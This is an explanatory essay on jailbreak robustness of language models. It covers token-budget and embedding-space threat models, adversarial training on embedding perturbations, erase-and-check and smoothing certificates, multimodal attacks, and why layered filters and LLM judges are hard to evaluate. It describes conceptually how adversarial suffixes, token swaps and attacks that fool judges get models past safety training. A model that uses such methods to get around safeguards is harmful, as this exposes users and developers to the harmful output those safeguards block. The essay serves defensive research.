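Text has no rule for keeping the correct answer unchanged that is as simple as limiting the norm of a perturbation to an image. Even a single edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The right answer also depends less on the input in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers want it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which changes the right answer, is not an interesting attack on a classifier, so researchers had to keep the altered picture close to the original. But a model should never give out instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt.

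The attacker doesn't need to hide the change either. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that people can easily spot the gibberish some attacks add to a prompt, but that this doesn't matter to someone typing to a machine. Researchers studying language models therefore usually let the attacker write anything, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

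One substitute for the l2 ball is a limit on how many tokens the attacker may add or replace. A stronger attacker can still do everything the limited one can, since anyone who can write a whole prompt can also add 20 tokens to an existing one.

The other substitute keeps the l2 norm but moves it inside the model. A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Write $E(v)$ for the embedding of token $v$. An l2 ball of radius ε around it contains the swap of $v$ for another token $w$ only if

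$$\|E(v) - E(w)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

A large enough l2 ball around a token's embedding contains the embeddings of all the tokens an attacker might swap in, along with vectors that match no token. An attacker who can choose any vector in the ball is therefore stronger than one who can only swap tokens. This reverses the usual inference, in which failure against small l2 perturbations implies failure against stronger attacks. Here, a model that withstands every change in the ball also withstands every swap, but a failure may depend on a vector that no text can produce. The same problem arises with malware, where researchers' edits can produce features that no working program could have.

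If the l2 ball is small, an attacker who perturbs embeddings within it and an attacker who swaps tokens can each make changes the other can't. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with nearby embeddings include the same word with and without a leading space, and some punctuation marks. They use the distances between embeddings to estimate how much a set of swaps could lower a model's safety score, but only a small fraction of swaps involve tokens close enough for the effect to be negligible. They present the estimate as a heuristic, and it doesn't cover changes that greatly alter the number of tokens.

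### Training on changes to embeddings

Training on embedding changes could help defend a model against text attacks, even if failing an embedding test may be only weak evidence that the model is vulnerable to them. Adversarial training needs a new attack at every step, and searching for one in text is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced that search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

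Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack looks for a change δ that makes the harmful answer more likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε in l2. The training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under that change:

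$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$. A model trained only on this objective could learn to refuse everything, so one version of the method mixes ordinary conversations into the training data, and another penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

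Finding one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run.

They tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against published attacks that use real text. Average robustness rose considerably for all of them. One attack that succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model succeeded on 10% against a comparable model trained on embeddings, though it still often succeeded against two of the other models. One model resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

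The budgets were between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Two embeddings of average size are that close only if the angle between them is below about six degrees, so the ball of allowed perturbations can hold very few token swaps. It holds no added tokens, because a longer prompt has more embeddings than the original. The protection against text attacks is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't follow from containment in the ball. It seems to come from the attacks used in training, since the same training without them made a model no more robust.

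Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's vulnerability to embedding changes and its vulnerability to one text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four data points, all versions of one small model, so the correlation is weak support for using the embedding test in place of the text test.

The trained models tended to refuse requests phrased like the ones in the training data, harmful or not, and to answer requests phrased in other ways. The R2D2 model was worse and refused "Tell me a story". Like the digit classifiers that counted bright pixels, these models scored well under attack while relying partly on an unsuitable feature.

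Later work has kept training on embedding changes and tried to fix the method's gaps. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on only embedding changes, or only a limited set of text attacks, generalises less well than training on both. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the method in a simplified model whose embedding is a linear map, to explain why training on embedding changes that no text can produce should help against text attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still works with embeddings because text attacks take a lot of compute.

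The most encouraging result for starting with weak attacks comes from Fu and others, as described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). Training on short added suffixes protected models against much longer ones. The suffix length they were protected against grew with the square of the length used in training. An attacker limited to short suffixes has a subset of the options of one who can use long suffixes, so this is a case where training against a strictly weaker attacker helped against a stronger one.

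None of this training provides a certified guarantee of robustness. Embedding attacks also require full access to the model, so Schwinn and colleagues regard them mainly as a testing tool for developers.

### Certificates for altered prompts

Kumar and colleagues produced the first certificates for harmful prompts with added tokens, using a method called erase-and-check. It relies on a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the method checks the full prompt, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, checking after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

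If an attacker added 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is guaranteed to flag the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. Certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, which can be measured without running any attacks. That accuracy was 92% when the filter was the language model Llama 2. It was 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier, on 120 test requests from the same collection as its training data.

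The method can also handle tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 50 tokens with up to 20 additions:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | about 800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 100 trillion |

With the small classifier, protecting against one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

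The guarantee covers only harmful requests that an attacker tries to pass off as safe. Kumar and colleagues reasonably say that attackers have little reason to make safe requests look harmful. But a filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100%, so that figure means little without the accuracy on safe prompts. This was 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when the filter was set to guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end.

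The guarantee can cause safe prompts to be flagged, because a harmless question can contain an alarming fragment. Deleting the last three words of "How do I kill a frozen program?" leaves "How do I kill". If the filter flags that fragment, the system has to flag the whole question. Kumar and colleagues reduced such errors by training DistilBERT to treat fragments of safe prompts as safe.

The certificate doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form, or one that the attacker has reworded. It also guarantees only the filter's label, not the language model's output.

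Replacing tokens is harder to certify than adding them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, adapted randomized smoothing to this problem. In one version they make many copies of a prompt, hide each token in each copy with probability β, and average a harm detector's scores over the copies. If $p_A$ is the average score on the original prompt, the average after an attacker has replaced $d$ tokens is at least

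$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The noise hides all $d$ replaced tokens in a fraction $\beta^d$ of the copies, and in those copies the original and altered prompts look the same. With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, that fraction is 1%. The guarantee relies only on these copies, so the detector has to flag prompts at a very low average score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, which for a yes-or-no detector means flagging a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful.

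Even a perfect score on the original can then certify at most four replaced tokens, because five would leave only 0.00001. With a threshold of 0.1, the average certificate in their tests fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using ordinary prompts from one benchmark, but say this doesn't independently measure how often the detector would flag harmless requests.

Using GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certified an average of 2.00 replaced tokens on 50 short harmful requests, and 2.02 with a variant that swaps tokens for random ones. These numbers are close to the most one should want, because on average only 2.12 tokens can be replaced before a request may stop being harmful. They estimated this limit by judging how many tokens in each request carry its harmful meaning. It is the counterpart in text of $\varepsilon^*$, the smallest change that alters an image's true label.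 When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the certificates stayed below seven.

The cleanest small-perturbation test for text leaves little room for progress on short prompts. A certificate for two replaced tokens is nearly as large as it should be, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds 20 tokens.

### Models that also accept images

Multimodal language models take images as well as text. The original test applies directly to the images, and containment holds for anyone who can upload an image file.

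Size and safety training do not make these models robust. Mangal and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can still manipulate large multimodal models that have been extensively trained on human feedback.

The purpose of the small budget depends on the failure being studied. If someone asks the model what a road sign says, a small change to the image doesn't change the right answer, just as with a classifier. If the concern is that the model produces harmful text, the right behaviour doesn't depend on the image, and the attacker could start from any image. In that case, an l2 limit of 0.5 only defines a weaker attacker that researchers can measure.

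Randomized smoothing can in principle certify a multimodal model's yes-or-no answer about a photograph, but running a large model on thousands of noisy copies would take a great deal of computation. Longer answers must first be converted into a verdict. Chen and colleagues describe how to do this with a judge that marks each answer safe or unsafe, but they expect useful certificates to be difficult to obtain, and a certificate could be no more reliable than the judge.

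### Why vaguer goals are harder to test

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, think the move to language models has further slowed a field that was already progressing slowly. A later version of their paper is more bluntly titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They say a decade of work has left even the "toy" problem of small norm-bounded changes largely unsolved, although everyone agreed on the attacker, the budget and how to measure success. They call robustness to such changes a meaningful necessary condition, and cite Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper mostly criticizes that threat model.

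From this they conclude that researchers who cannot make progress on carefully defined problems have little hope with vaguer ones. That is a sensible judgement about research, but containment doesn't support it for text. A chatbot that reads only text never faces an attacker who changes pixels, so it could be secure while image classifiers remain weak.

Rando and colleagues discuss a reason why jailbreaks might be an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, some of them harmless in isolation, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never output and to check that it never does.

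Containment does apply to another of their examples, in which some developers want to release a model's parameters and still prevent misuse. An attacker with the parameters can retrain the model as well as write any prompt, so a model that fails against a prompt also fails against this attacker.

Their argument about measurement is stronger. Scoring an attack on a classifier only requires comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether a piece of text is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. The judge may count a useless answer as a success because it isn't a refusal. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model. And a defence that uses the same judge internally to block whatever it flags as harmful gets a perfect score by construction.

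Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images, where they follow the gradient and do better than people. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found more severe failures in language models than automated methods did, so surviving an automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

Schwinn and colleagues add that giving the attack an unlimited budget no longer works as a sanity check. Attacks on language models already have no budget limit, and automated ones still often fail against undefended models.

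One proposal is to study smaller problems with clear answers. Researchers could test only whether a model obeys explicit instructions to use slurs, since a program can detect slurs far more reliably than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden phrase. They would then know that a successful prompt exists, so they could conclude that an attack is weak if it fails to find one.

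The slur test could serve as a first test in the sense of the 2019 guidance. If a model is supposed to refuse slurs and doesn't, it also fails the broader requirement to refuse harmful requests. The hidden-key test measures the quality of attacks, and its results can't be used to judge the safety of any other model.

### Protecting systems already in use

Schwinn and colleagues describe an objection to their own position, which is that companies can't wait for researchers to solve the small problems first and rarely rely on the model alone. Testing the model by itself leaves out the prompt filters, detectors that check the model's answers, and monitoring for unusual use that a real attacker may have to get past.

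The containment argument compares two attackers facing the same system, so a model can fail a test without the whole system failing. For example, a small change might make the model write something harmful, but a detector could then block the answer. Detectors could do little for image classifiers, because a wrong label such as "gibbon" is not suspicious in itself, but they can check a paragraph of instructions for harmful content. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong experimental results for such filters.

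Layered defenses multiply protection only if they fail on different inputs. If a model complies with one harmful request in ten and a detector independently misses one harmful answer in ten, about one harmful request in a hundred gets through. An attacker who searches for prompts that defeat both will succeed more often. Trials based on ordinary misuse can therefore give a fair estimate of how much harm the layers prevent, but a poor estimate of what a determined expert could do.

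Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users, but they object that outsiders can't test these systems properly because companies keep the layers secret and change them without notice. When an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one attack. Rando and colleagues also think the field may be making failures rarer, but they see almost no improvement in preventing the worst case.

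They ask authors to say whether a paper is about practical security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A company about to release a chatbot needs trials of the whole system against realistic misuse more urgently than it needs bounded tests on a fixed, public model. Bounded tests are more useful to a researcher comparing two training methods, because someone else can repeat them a year later.
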